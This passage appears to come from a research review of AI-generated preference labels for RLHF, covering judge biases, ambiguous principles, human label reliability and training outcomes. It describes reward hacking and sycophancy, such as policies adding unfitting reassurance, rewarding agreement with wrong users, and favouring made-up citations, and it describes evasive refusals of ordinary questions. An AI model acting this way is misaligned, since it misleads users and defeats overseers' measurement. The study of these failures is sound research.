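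Averaging the labeller's answers from both response orders, as Lee and colleagues did, removes most of the position bias, but it often leaves a label close to 50–50, which gives the preference model little training signal. Shuffling the order also helps, because a labeller that favours the first response then makes mistakes in favour of good and bad responses alike, and these largely cancel out over a big dataset. Shuffling doesn't correct a preference for long answers, because that preference always favours the same kind of response.

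Zhou and colleagues measured 12 such biases in 18 judges, using pairs with human labels. For most of the biases, they had a language model rewrite both responses so that the worse one gained a superficial attraction and the better one lost it. In their illustration, one response correctly states that 0.9 is greater than 0.11, and the other states the reverse but cites an authoritative-sounding book. Another model checked that the better response was still better. The researchers then counted how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong. The table shows five of the biases and, in the last row, a net figure calculated from the study's counts of changed verdicts:

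| What favoured the worse response | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 66.0% | 11.2% | 22.5% | 30.5% | 13.0% |
| Attractive formatting | 41.1% | 22.1% | 17.6% | 13.7% | 12.2% |
| First position | 52.8% | 9.6% | 7.9% | 9.1% | 25.4% |
| A note that most people prefer it | 43.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 8.8% | 22.6% |
| Citations | 28.2% | 3.1% | 10.6% | 5.6% | 5.8% |
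| All 12 biases | 35.2% | 10.2% | 11.8% | 12.3% | 12.4% |
| Net loss of accuracy, in points | 21.5 | 2.1 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 2.2 |

The last row matters because any change to a pair changes some verdicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times, so its accuracy over 4,504 pairs fell by only about two points. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from right to wrong 1,087 times and from wrong to right 118 times. Newer models therefore have much weaker biases than the overall rates of 10 to 12 percent suggest, although the net figure may obscure a strong bias by averaging it with several weak ones.

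The position test would also miss a judge that favours the second response, as the two smaller PaLM 2 models did, because it only moves the worse response into first place. The researchers designed the pairs to mislead, so the results show how easily a judge can be swayed but don't measure how often this happens on ordinary data.

As Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant warned, an agreement rate can hide such habits. Two of the preference models in the study each judged 83 percent of the original pairs correctly, but the misleading changes reversed 23 percent of one model's correct judgments and 11 percent of the other's.

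Human annotators can share AI labellers' preference for longer answers, and those in Li and colleagues' study preferred more detailed ones. But people disagree about how much detail is right, which was the most common cause of diverging preferences in both of Zhang, Wang and colleagues' datasets, whereas a single AI labeller applies the same preference to every pair.

An AI labeller may also favour its own writing. *SpecEval* (2025) used three models as judges to test how well models follow their developers' published rules. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 each gave slightly higher scores to their own responses when applying their own developer's rules. This bias could affect methods such as Constitutional AI, in which a model labels responses from a model like itself.

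### Unclear and conflicting principles

Labellers can read the same written principles differently, even though such principles are meant to make labels more consistent. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three AI judges the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec, a detailed public document about how the company's models should behave. The judges decided whether 5,000 responses from OpenAI models complied with it. The prompts set two values against each other, such as doing what the user asks and giving sound business advice.

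Claude 4 Sonnet flagged a problem in 48.1 percent of the responses, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 36.5 percent and o3 in 35.5 percent. Pairs of judges agreed 67.5 to 76.8 percent of the time, and Fleiss' kappa across all three was 0.42. Differences in strictness explain only part of the disagreement. If Claude had only been stricter than o3, there would be almost no responses that o3 flagged and Claude did not. But the two disagreed on 32.5 percent of responses, so given their totals, Claude must have flagged about 22.5 percent that o3 did not, and o3 about 10 percent that Claude did not.

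The study didn't collect human verdicts, but the disagreement among the three judges limits how well they could match a person's. The pairwise rates imply that the judges split on about 42 percent of the responses. At most two of them can match a person's verdict on each of those, so the average agreement of all three with any one person can't exceed about 86 percent.

After reading the disagreements, the researchers attribute most of them to different interpretations of the rules rather than oversight. In one case, a parent asks for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. The response omits both, lists many other topics, and contains nothing false. o3 rated it acceptable, but Claude marked it as breaking the requirement to be factual because it leaves out well-established theories. The rules don't specify whether an omission can be inaccurate, and two people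 could disagree in the same way.

Some principles also conflict outright. Under the Model Spec, models should assume that users have good intentions, but the spec also restricts dangerous content. If a request could serve either research or harm, both answering and refusing may break a rule. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues tested five OpenAI models and found that all five broke the rules, according to a majority of the judges, on 0.7 percent of the prompts where the models behaved alike and 9.7 percent of those where they differed most. The rules themselves are a likely cause when very different answers all break them.

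Principles may also lack the detail needed to separate two responses. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all the models declined to explain how to make a firearm. Some suggested legal ways to stay safe and others offered no alternatives, but the judges found every response compliant. A preference labeller choosing between two such refusals would have to rely on its own preferences, because the rules wouldn't favour either one.

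Agreement is higher on criteria that a judge can check. In the *GIM* benchmark (2026), five AI models judged answers against detailed criteria. The average kappa between pairs of judges was 0.868 for quantitative reasoning and 0.682 for more subjective criteria about constraints. Ryu and colleagues' AI judges matched people on 12 of 13 pairs for grammar and 22 of 29 for fluency. A developer could therefore replace "choose the more respectful response" with specific things to look for, but the labels would then cover only those things.

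A clear principle can still reward the wrong behaviour. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus write scoring instructions for values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Although their request didn't mention agreeing with the user, the supportiveness instructions rewarded responses that "validate their views", and the social harmony instructions told the judge to avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, the Meta researchers trained one small model with these instructions and another with instructions that favoured the opposite value.

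Across 20 values, models trained for the value wrongly agreed with users in 39.9 percent of test cases, compared with 36.9 percent for models trained for its opposite. The rate was higher for the models trained for the value in all 20 cases. But the researchers had chosen these values because they seemed likely to make models wrongly agree with users. When they picked 20 values at random, the rate was higher for some values and lower for others.

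People also lean, though weakly, towards responses that agree with the user. In HH-RLHF, the preferred response agreed with the user more than the rejected one did in 35.5 percent of pairs, and less in 24.9 percent. In another dataset, labelled by annotators from five countries, the figures were 15.8 and 14.3 percent. An AI labeller told to be supportive could therefore favour agreement consistently where people favour it only slightly, while every label correctly followed the written principle.

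### Which disagreements a better labeller would remove

A single mismatch with a stored label doesn't show why the labels differ, but a few checks can narrow down the cause. Asking more people about the pair shows whether they are divided. A reference answer shows whether the labeller was wrong. Swapping the order of the responses, or making the worse one longer, tests whether the labeller favours a particular position or longer responses. Giving the same principle to another model may show that the principle is ambiguous.

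| Kind of disagreement | Where it concentrates | Would a better labeller remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| People are divided | Length, format, underspecified prompts, ways of refusing | No. It could at least give a label close to the human split |
| Missing skill | Problems the labeller can't solve or check | Yes, and reference answers help even without a better model |
| Position | Small models and close pairs | Mostly, but asking in both orders is cheaper |
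| Length, formatting and other surface features | Pairs in which the worse response looks better | Partly. Newer models are swayed less, but still to some degree |
| Complying or refusing | Prompts that may be harmful | Only where people agree. Elsewhere the developer has to set a policy |
| Unclear or conflicting principles | Requests that set two values against each other | No. Somebody has to rewrite the principles |

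## Whether the human label is the right standard

A human label can depend on how the question was worded and who was chosen to answer it. A mismatch with that label is therefore not necessarily the AI labeller's mistake, though the comparisons so far have mostly treated it as one. Anthropic changed both the wording and the raters between its two 2022 papers, and its measurements of harmlessness changed too.

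### Evasive answers and new instructions

The HH-RLHF crowdworkers had to pick the more harmful response in each pair, so a model could hardly do better than refuse. In their paper on the dataset, Bai and colleagues say that "I can't answer that" is probably enough for a very good score on a red-team prompt. Refusing is also easy to learn, because the model only has to recognise a harmful request. Each conversation continued from the more harmful response, so the models never learned what a skilled reply would look like later in a conversation. The researchers had hoped for a "hostage negotiator", a model that explains what is wrong with a request and tries to talk the user out of it. Instead, some of their early models recommended therapy to anyone who expressed any displeasure.

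For the tests in *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic told crowdworkers to prefer the more thoughtful and open response over the evasive one if both were similarly harmless. In the earlier paper, the model trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness had scored much higher on harmlessness than the one trained only for helpfulness, but the gap was much smaller under the new instruction. The harmlessness score of the model trained for both fell late in training. Bai and colleagues suspect that the model was becoming more evasive and that workers now penalized this.

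Besides changing the instruction, Anthropic had moved its tests from the platforms MTurk and Upwork to Surge AI and trained its models from a different starting point. Isolating the effect of the wording would require the same workers to judge the same pairs under both instructions.

In an example from the appendix of *Constitutional AI*, a user asks, "What is the best career path if you're a woman?" The model trained on human harmlessness labels replies that it cannot respond. The model trained on AI labels recommends any career that the user is passionate about and that uses her skills, and adds that flexible hours and equal opportunities also matter. Suppose a crowdworker under the old instruction had preferred the refusal, and an AI labeller prefers the answer. If the labeller's principles include avoiding evasive responses, it should disagree with the stored label. However, none of the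 paper's 16 principles mentions evasiveness. Three mention helpfulness, so whether the labeller had any written reason to prefer the answer depended on which principle the researchers drew.

Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own crowdworkers on only about 63 percent of roughly 320 pairs from the earlier dataset. A labeller that reproduced the researchers' judgments perfectly would therefore have scored lower on those pairs than the 69 to 72 percent that PaLM 2 reached on harmlessness. The sample may have been unusually hard, since the preference model was also several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

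### Three roles for a human rater

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three things developers may want from raters: an extension of the developers' own judgment, evidence, and a decision that the raters have the authority to make. The mismatch on the career question means something different in each case.

Under the extension model, raters stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every pair. OpenAI's researchers worked this way on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. They wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they tended to reject raters who agreed with them less than 75 percent of the time. If the designers want the career question answered, the AI labeller is right because it chose what they would have chosen. The crowdworker's label is wrong, or left over from an old instruction, and the designers can overrule it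 without further argument.

Under the evidence model, a rater's judgment gives designers a reason to believe something they didn't already know. If the judgment concerns a fact, such as whether the career advice would hurt anyone, the mismatch should make the designers less sure of both labels and lead them to consult someone who knows more. If it instead concerns what a community finds acceptable, each rater's label is one response to a poll. When 70 percent of a representative sample prefer the answer, an AI label of 0.70 is exactly right, even though 30 percent would have chosen the refusal.

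Under the authority model, a representative group decides how the system should behave, and the designers have agreed to be guided by it. If the group chooses the refusal and the AI labeller chooses the answer, the labeller is wrong, even if the answer is harmless and everyone at the company likes it better. A single crowdworker doesn't have this authority, and neither did the HH-RLHF workers as a group, because about 20 people supplied roughly 80 percent of the early data and Anthropic selected workers mainly for how well they conversed.

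Coyne places HH-RLHF under the evidence model because Anthropic let the workers interpret "harmful" for themselves. Constitutional AI is a mixture, because the designers extend their own judgment by choosing the principles, and the labeller then supplies evidence from its training text about what the words mean and when they apply. A constitutional labeller can therefore disagree with a crowdworker because the designers and the crowdworker want different things, or because the labeller has misread the principle. Both kinds of disagreement lower the agreement rate equally, although only a misreading is a labelling error.

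The raters' role also determines whether agreement among them is worth measuring. Coyne considers it a reasonable check when raters are judging by a single standard, whether a fact or the designers' view. If they represent a divided public, low agreement isn't a sign of bad work, and a developer who removes dissenting raters discards opinions the project was meant to collect. Replacement tests have the same limit, because an AI scores better on them by preserving agreement.

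Coyne recommends separating the qualities that raters judge and choosing a role for each. Designers could decide on tone, people with the relevant knowledge could check a medication dose, and a representative public could decide whether a model should take sides on a political controversy. Some evidence suggests that separate questions help. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed on 69.0 percent of helpfulness comparisons and 66.5 percent of safety comparisons, compared with 61.7 percent when they gave a single overall preference. But separating the questions doesn't settle which role suits harmlessness. Someone who thinks harm is a matter of fact will want evidence about it, while someone who thinks reasonable people can permanently disagree about it may want a vote. Coyne acknowledges that this is effectively a question in metaethics.

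### Ratings without a settled preference

All three roles assume that raters have a view to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often don't. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse. He found that on some issues people's answers changed almost at random when interviewers asked the same question months later. Some of these answers are "non-attitudes", which people give to be cooperative although they have no opinion. Others are "constructed preferences", which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. A crowdworker comparing the two replies to the career question might choose the refusal when thinking about stereotypes and the answer when thinking about usefulness.

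The researchers looked for such instability in two public datasets with ratings from 0 to 100. In PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot responses, they found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical items. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them (20 percent). In PluriHarms, which contains ratings of how harmful prompts are, the scores differed by at least that much in 240 of 673 cases (36 percent), although the prompts being compared were less alike. One PRISM annotator rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 at different times. A PluriHarms annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

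The researchers classified the 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, response and model were identical but the ratings were inconsistent. They attributed 25 of these inconsistencies to non-attitudes, 14 to constructed preferences, four to confusion about the task, and one to a real but unsettled opinion. The categories depend partly on the content, since people have little basis for a preference about a greeting. On questions involving values, which are closer to harmlessness labels, most cases were constructed preferences, which the researchers treat as weak but usable information.

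The effect on harm ratings may matter more. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated content about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half. Filtering out the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict for 18.6 percent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency. Another explanation is that someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a preference model.

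Part of this may not carry over to preference labels. A person whose use of a 100-point scale drifts from day to day could still pick the same response from a pair every time. A developer can test this by showing raters some pairs twice. If a rater repeats an earlier choice 80 percent of the time, and is equally inconsistent on every pair, a labeller that always picks the response the rater chooses more often will match a single label from that rater about 89 percent of the time, and the other 11 percent will be due to the rater's inconsistency rather than the labeller's errors.

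Showing raters the same pair twice won't reveal that they understand the question differently. If "helpful" means informative to one person and comforting to another, each may give the same answer every time. An AI labeller can just as consistently apply a reading that nobody intended.

Ghafouri and colleagues extend their argument to the principles behind Constitutional AI and to AI judges. They didn't test this extension, but the reasoning is plausible. People who write or vote on a principle such as "avoid evasive answers" are also responding to a particular wording, and might reject the principle after seeing how it affects answers to the career question. Doubts about human ratings therefore don't automatically justify trusting written principles more.

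### The case for an outside human reference

If stored human labels reflect outdated instructions and passing moods, a developer might prefer to check only whether the AI labeller followed its principles. Unless a person does this check, the only judge is another model, which relies on its own interpretation of those principles.

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how much language models differ in applying the same principles. They used language models to infer short principles from three datasets of human choices, then gave the same principles and pairs of responses to six models. When two models both classed a principle as applicable, their answers about which response it favoured matched about 72 percent of the time. When a single model was asked again, its answers matched 80.5 percent of the time. Much of the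 disagreement therefore comes from individual models giving inconsistent answers, and changing the model adds about eight points.

A list of principles also doesn't determine what to do when they conflict. Clifford and colleagues had a model pick a response after reading the whole list, then compared its choice with a simple majority vote over its verdicts on the separate principles. The two methods agreed on 73.4 percent of test pairs, and on 78.4 percent after the researchers refined the principles. On the career question, a principle about offence might favour the refusal while one about helpfulness favoured the answer, and the labeller would settle the conflict by a rule that nobody wrote down. Clifford and colleagues conclude that researchers should evaluate a constitution together with the model that applies it.

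Anthropic's principles leave similar room for interpretation. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) turned 56 principles from Claude's constitution into rules and asked five open models whether responses in real conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the majority in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85 percent of conversations. These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because Anthropic wrote the principles for choosing between two responses, and many everyday conversations have nothing to do with humanity's benefit.

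He and colleagues made the models more consistent by telling them how to interpret the rules, for example narrowly or broadly. However, five models can agree on a reading that the people who wrote the rule would reject. Courts have appeals and precedents for such cases, and the researchers point out that AI training has no equivalent.

Agreement among many models can also hide a legitimate disagreement among people. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 answers to Thai bar exam questions. Where the grading rules did not specify what to do, two examiners interpreted them one way and the third another way, and both interpretations were coherent. Twenty-two of the models gave grades in or near the majority's range, and none reproduced the third examiner's interpretation. A developer who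 consulted only the models would have seen near-consensus and had no reason to suspect that the rules were unclear.

Human labels can also reveal errors that a test based on the principles would miss, such as the reversed harmlessness labels of Yang and colleagues' smallest labeller. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) describes a subtler error in preference models trained to recognise particular behavioural traits named in written principles. As larger models learned to identify the traits, their accuracy fell on 500 harmlessness questions on which four crowdworkers had all agreed. A test limited to the traits would have shown only the improvement. Requiring unanimity makes the human labels more reliable but leaves out the contested cases.

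Human labels are useful as an outside reference even if they are noisy, because people and models make mistakes for different reasons. This independence is easily lost, for example when the model has been trained on human preferences. OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking rank responses by applying the company's Model Spec, and found about 80 percent agreement with the public's rankings. But the company had already trained the model on human preference data, and it says this probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec. The agreement may therefore reflect that training as much as the written rules.

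### Choosing the raters

The question to be answered determines who should provide the reference labels.

| Reference | What it can validate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | Whether labels match ordinary readers' reactions under a given instruction | They rarely check facts, and a few people may supply most of the labels |
| Trained raters | Whether the labeller applies written criteria as the trainers intend | Selecting raters for agreement makes high agreement less informative |
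| Experts | Facts and professional standards | They may lack a shared standard |
| Authors of the principles | Whether the labeller reads the principles as the authors meant them | They can't show that the principles are good ones |
| Affected users | Whether a response helps or hurts the people it concerns | They may overlook false claims and harm to others |

Bai and colleagues didn't expect crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and found that the workers often preferred responses with broken web links. Experts can also be an unreliable standard because they may disagree with each other. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), mental health experts rated chatbot responses. For one factor, boundaries, the intraclass correlation was 0.087, so less than a tenth of the variation in scores came from differences between the responses. The experts disagreed most about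 suicide and self-harm, where a developer would most want their help. Averaging their scores would produce a label that none of them had given.

The people who wrote a principle are the best judges of what they meant, but some principles have no identifiable author. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), about 1,000 American adults proposed and voted on principles, and the researchers rewrote the most widely supported statements as instructions for choosing between responses. Neither the researchers nor any single participant can say with authority what such a principle requires in a hard case. A developer could ask a similar group about the case.

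For the career question, the affected users are women looking for advice. They may notice harms that other raters miss, including the insult of having an ordinary question about women treated as too dangerous to answer. Even a few of their judgments can reveal such a harm, but deciding on behalf of the public would require a representative sample.

A choice alone doesn't show why a rater made it. In follow-up work, OpenAI asked members of the public to rank responses and then rate six criteria on a scale from −10 (a response should avoid this) to 10 (a response should do this). Participants could also add their own criteria. On the career question, such ratings could distinguish people who chose the refusal because they find any advice based on gender offensive from people who chose it only because the instructions mentioned harm. An AI labeller that prefers the answer disagrees with the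 first group but may not really disagree with the second.

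## Training experiments on AI and human labels

Developers measure agreement mainly because they expect labels that match people's choices to produce a model that people prefer. Lee and colleagues tested this by training policies on the same pairs, with either human or AI labels, and having people judge the results.

### The same pipeline with either kind of label

All the policies and preference models started from the smallest version of PaLM 2, and the largest version supplied the AI labels. In the tests of summarization, helpfulness and harmlessness, the researchers compared both trained policies with a baseline, the policy before reinforcement learning. People ranked the summaries and the answers in the helpfulness test from best to worst, without ties, and marked each answer in the harmlessness test as harmless or harmful. Three people judged each item.

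The trained policies also wrote longer summaries, averaging 164 characters with AI labels and 161 with human labels, against 132 for the baseline. Since length can sway a rater, the researchers fitted a curve relating length to preference and estimated how each policy would have done with responses of equal length. In this table, the first two columns give win rates over the baseline, and the third gives the share of harmless answers, which was 64 percent for the baseline:

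| | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on AI labels | 71% | 63% | 88% |
| Policy trained on human labels | 73% | 64% | 76% |
| AI labels, adjusted for length | 59% | 61% | 91% |
| Human labels, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% | 78% |
| Accuracy of the preference model, AI labels | 74.2% | 67.8% | 69.7% |
| Accuracy of the preference model, human labels | 79.3% | 76.0% | 72.1% |

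The last two rows show how often each preference model picked the response that people preferred in pairs kept out of training. The models trained on AI labels did worse on all three tasks, by as much as eight points on helpfulness. Yet people liked the policies trained on the two kinds of labels about equally on summaries and helpfulness, and the policy trained on AI labels was significantly more harmless. When raters compared the two policies directly, they chose the one trained on AI labels in 50 percent of comparisons for summaries and 52 percent for helpfulness, or 47 and 50 percent after the length adjustment.

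The accuracy test favours human labels because the test labels come from the same source as the human training labels. A preference model can raise its score by learning those raters' habits, such as the HH-RLHF crowdworkers' preference for evasive answers, which other people may not share. For summaries, the researchers also gave the two preference models slightly different starting points, choosing the one that worked better for each. A shared starting point would have left a similar gap in accuracy.

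Some details of the experiment may have favoured the AI labels. To choose the final version of each policy, the researchers had a language model compare four candidates with the baseline and then read a dozen examples themselves. If that model's preferences matched the AI labeller's, this step could have helped the policy trained on AI labels. The harmless rate also does not measure usefulness, so a policy that refused every request would score 100 percent. The three tasks are also all ones where training worked. On a fourth dataset, neither kind of label gave a meaningful improvement after the correction for length.

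### Higher agreement and better policies

Lee and colleagues also trained two summarising policies that differed only in the AI labeller's prompt. The first used the short instruction, and the second used the detailed one with reasoning, which had raised agreement by 1.9 points. People preferred the second policy 59 percent of the time, or 55 percent after the length adjustment. The small gain in agreement went with a better policy, even though that policy's preference model was less accurate, at 74.2 percent against 77.9 percent.

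A third set of labels, from the smallest PaLM 2 model, makes the pattern harder to read:

| Labels for summaries | Agreement of the labels | Accuracy of the preference model | Policy's win rate over the baseline | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest labeller, detailed prompt, main experiment | 78.0% | 74.2% | 71% | 59% |
| Largest labeller, detailed prompt, prompt experiment | 78.0% | 74.2% | 67% | 63% |
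| Largest labeller, short prompt | 76.1% | 77.9% | 63% | 59% |
| Smallest labeller | 62.7% | 66.4% | 68% | 59% |

The smallest labeller agreed with people 15 points less often than the largest, but the policy trained on its labels did only three points worse against the baseline. That difference wasn't statistically significant and disappears after the length adjustment. The first two rows used the same labelling method and still differ by four points, so small differences in win rate between separate experiments aren't reliable. There are too few policies to establish how much each point of agreement improves a policy, and Lee and colleagues call for more rigorous tests.

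The smallest labeller's mistakes may have been unusually harmless. Its strong position bias left many near-ties after averaging, which didn't train the preference model to prefer bad summaries. This would also explain why the preference model agreed with people more often than the labels did, although the two agreement rates were measured on different sets of pairs.

Some of the information in a labeller's judgments may be lost before it reaches the policy. In the variant without preference labels, the same small labeller rated the policy's responses directly during training. That policy beat the baseline 74 percent of the time, and people preferred it to the one trained on the small labeller's preference labels in 60 percent of comparisons (56 percent after the length adjustment). The researchers suggest that a preference model becomes outdated as the policy changes, because it learned from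 the starting policy's responses.

Combining human and AI labels didn't help. A summarising policy trained on both beat the baseline 71 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for one trained on human labels alone, and raters liked the two about equally. Lee and colleagues suggest trying other combinations, such as training on AI labels first and then human labels, or using far more AI labels than human ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes 2026 theoretical work that proves conditions under which many biased AI labels and a few good human ones can together recover people's preferences.

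Other training experiments confirm that the labelling method matters. *Curriculum-RLAIF* (2025) compared its own versions of two methods, Constitutional AI and that of Lee and colleagues, which differed only in how they labelled the pairs. Lee and colleagues' method produced better policies, and its lead over Constitutional AI was larger than its lead over RLCD, which uses no labeller.

However, an improvement after training on AI labels doesn't prove that the labels were good. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) examined a common method in which a model first imitates GPT-3.5's answers and then learns from GPT-4's preference labels. The second step often raised win rates by more than ten points. But training the model to imitate GPT-4's answers instead did as well or better, and after that, GPT-4's labels added little.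 Much of the labels' apparent benefit therefore came from using a stronger model than GPT-3.5. GPT-4 also judged the results, which should have favoured training on its labels. Lee and colleagues' results with the smallest labeller fit this explanation less easily, because that labeller was no larger than the policy it helped to train.

### How crowdworkers rated the Constitutional AI models

Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers talk to pairs of models and choose the better response at each turn. They collected 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, covering 24 versions of their models, and converted the results into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and on the usual scale a model that leads by 100 points is preferred about 64 percent of the time.

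The models trained on AI harmlessness labels scored significantly higher on harmlessness than those trained on human labels, and were less harmful at any given level of helpfulness. Having the AI labeller reason before choosing a label made the final model slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

This experiment compared two whole methods, so it is weaker evidence about the labels than Lee and colleagues' experiment. The constitutional policy started from a model that had already learned from its own rewritten answers, while the other policies started from a pretrained model. The crowdworkers also had instructions to mark down evasive answers, which the older human labels had rewarded. In a separate measure that didn't use direct comparisons, a language model trained on people's ratings of whole conversations estimated how harmful the responses to 64 red-team prompts were. By this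 measure, the policy trained on human harmlessness labels and the constitutional policies all became less harmful during training, although the researchers warn that the scores may be poorly calibrated.

A policy can overdo what a labeller prefers, as the overtrained constitutional models did with stock phrases of comfort. Asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model clearly rejected the idea, then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." A labeller comparing two refusals could reasonably prefer the kinder one, but a policy rewarded for kindness adds the reassurance whether or not it fits. Bai and colleagues describe this as an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it.

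An agreement rate probably would not have revealed the problem in advance, because few of the test pairs would have shown whether the fiftieth reassurance was still an improvement. Li and colleagues' model had failed in a similar way, winning more comparisons while giving fewer satisfactory answers.

### Accurate preference models that teach slowly

A preference model's accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher score, but a policy's training also depends on how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow when all the policy's likely responses score almost the same, however accurately the model ranks them. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the scores. If the variance falls to an eighth, this lower bound doubles.

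One experiment used an existing reward model in place of human preferences, so the true score of every response was known. It compared six preference models. Five were trained on different mixtures of stored responses and responses from the policy itself. The sixth used the true scores, compressed into a narrower range without changing their order. It ranked every pair correctly, but policies trained with it improved more slowly than policies trained with less accurate models. After one pass through the training data, improvement in the true score had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of a model's scores and −0.28 with its accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy predicted improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94.

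The negative correlation partly reflects the artificial sixth model, so it doesn't mean accuracy is harmful. Accuracy also matters more as training continues, because a policy trained with an inaccurate model eventually stops improving or gets worse. But the result may explain Lee and colleagues' prompt experiment. A labeller that reasons first usually gives more confident labels, and these may have produced larger score gaps and faster learning despite the less accurate preference model. This is a guess, because Lee and colleagues didn't measure the spread.

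Measured accuracy also depends on the source of the test pairs. Razin and colleagues trained one preference model only on stored responses, and it was right on 76.2 percent of stored pairs but only 58.7 percent of pairs written by the policy. Another, trained only on the policy's responses, was right on 63.0 percent of stored pairs and 66.0 percent of the policy's pairs. A developer who checked only stored pairs would choose the first model, although models that did well on stored pairs and badly on the policy's own responses tended to work poorly for training the policy.

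### Random errors

The effect of labelling errors depends on whether they follow a pattern. Suppose a label counts as +1 if it favours the better response and −1 if it favours the worse one, and a labeller gets a random share e of the pairs wrong. The average signal is

(1 − e) · 1 + e · (−1) = 1 − 2e.

When 10 percent of the labels are wrong, the signal shrinks to 0.8 of its error-free strength, and when 25 percent are wrong, it shrinks to 0.5. It still points towards the better response in both cases, but disappears when 50 percent are wrong. A hundred labels with 25 errors give the better responses a net lead of 50, the same as 50 labels without errors.

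The preference model keeps the right order as well. If people prefer response A with probability P, and random errors then flip a share e of the labels, A wins with probability

P′ = e + (1 − 2e)P.

As long as e is below one half, P′ is above 50 percent whenever P is, so the errors pull the scores closer together without changing which response scores higher. With 10 percent of labels flipped, a response that everyone prefers wins 90 percent of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 2.2.

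*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some of the labels in HelpSteer2 with random ones and tested the resulting preference models on RewardBench, a set of comparisons with known answers. Accuracy was 80.4 percent with a quarter of the labels replaced, 75.7 percent with half replaced and 53.2 percent with all replaced. Accuracy on the safety questions stayed at or above 74.3 percent unless all the labels were random, which suggests that many safety preferences are easy to learn even from poor data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used 300,000 comparisons in which 33.6 percent of the labels differed from the noiseless ones. The scaling trend had the same form as with clean labels, but the researchers expect that noisy labels require more comparisons before the trend shows clearly.

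Similar arithmetic applies when an automatic checker marks single answers right or wrong and the policy learns from its verdicts. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that the direction of learning depends on

J = TPR − FPR,

where TPR is the share of right answers the checker accepts and FPR the share of wrong ones. If it errs equally often on both, J is again 1 − 2e. The policy improves when J is positive, drifts when it is zero and gets worse when it is negative. The labels from Yang and colleagues' smallest labeller, which pointed the wrong way on harmlessness, are the preference-label equivalent of a negative J.

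Real training tolerates random errors less reliably than the theory implies. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty checkers. In one experiment, flipping the rewards for 40 percent of the questions lowered a model's final score on a maths test only from 75.85 to 72.02 percent, but a different model collapsed at 30 percent. Accepting bad answers also did more damage than rejecting good ones, even when J was the same.

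### A systematic error on 4 percent of pairs

Errors in real preference data are seldom this random. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that they tend to cluster on complex or ambiguous prompts. Some also favour a particular kind of response.

Suppose that in 4 percent of pairs one response cites a made-up source, and a labeller that can't check references always prefers that response. If its other labels are all right, its agreement rate is 96 percent. A second labeller that makes random errors on 4 percent of all pairs has the same agreement rate and the same average signal, 0.92. Its signal is 0.92 on every kind of pair, but the first labeller's is +1 on most pairs and −1 on those with made-up sources, so training on the first labeller's labels favours responses that cite made-up sources.

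The policy can then produce more responses that belong in the slice. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, with a weight β. If made-up sources add b points to a response's score, and nothing else distinguishes the responses, the policy that earns the most reward after the penalty satisfies

p′/(1 − p′) = p/(1 − p) · e^(b/β),

where p is the share of responses with made-up sources before training and p′ the share afterwards. If the share starts at 2 percent and the bonus is one point, it would end up as follows:

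| Weight of the penalty, β | Responses with made-up sources after training |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% |
| 0.2 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% |

Developers normally stop before a policy reaches this end point, and the right weight depends on the scale of the scores. The calculation still shows why the 4 percent in the test set does not limit the damage, because how often the error occurs depends on the policy.

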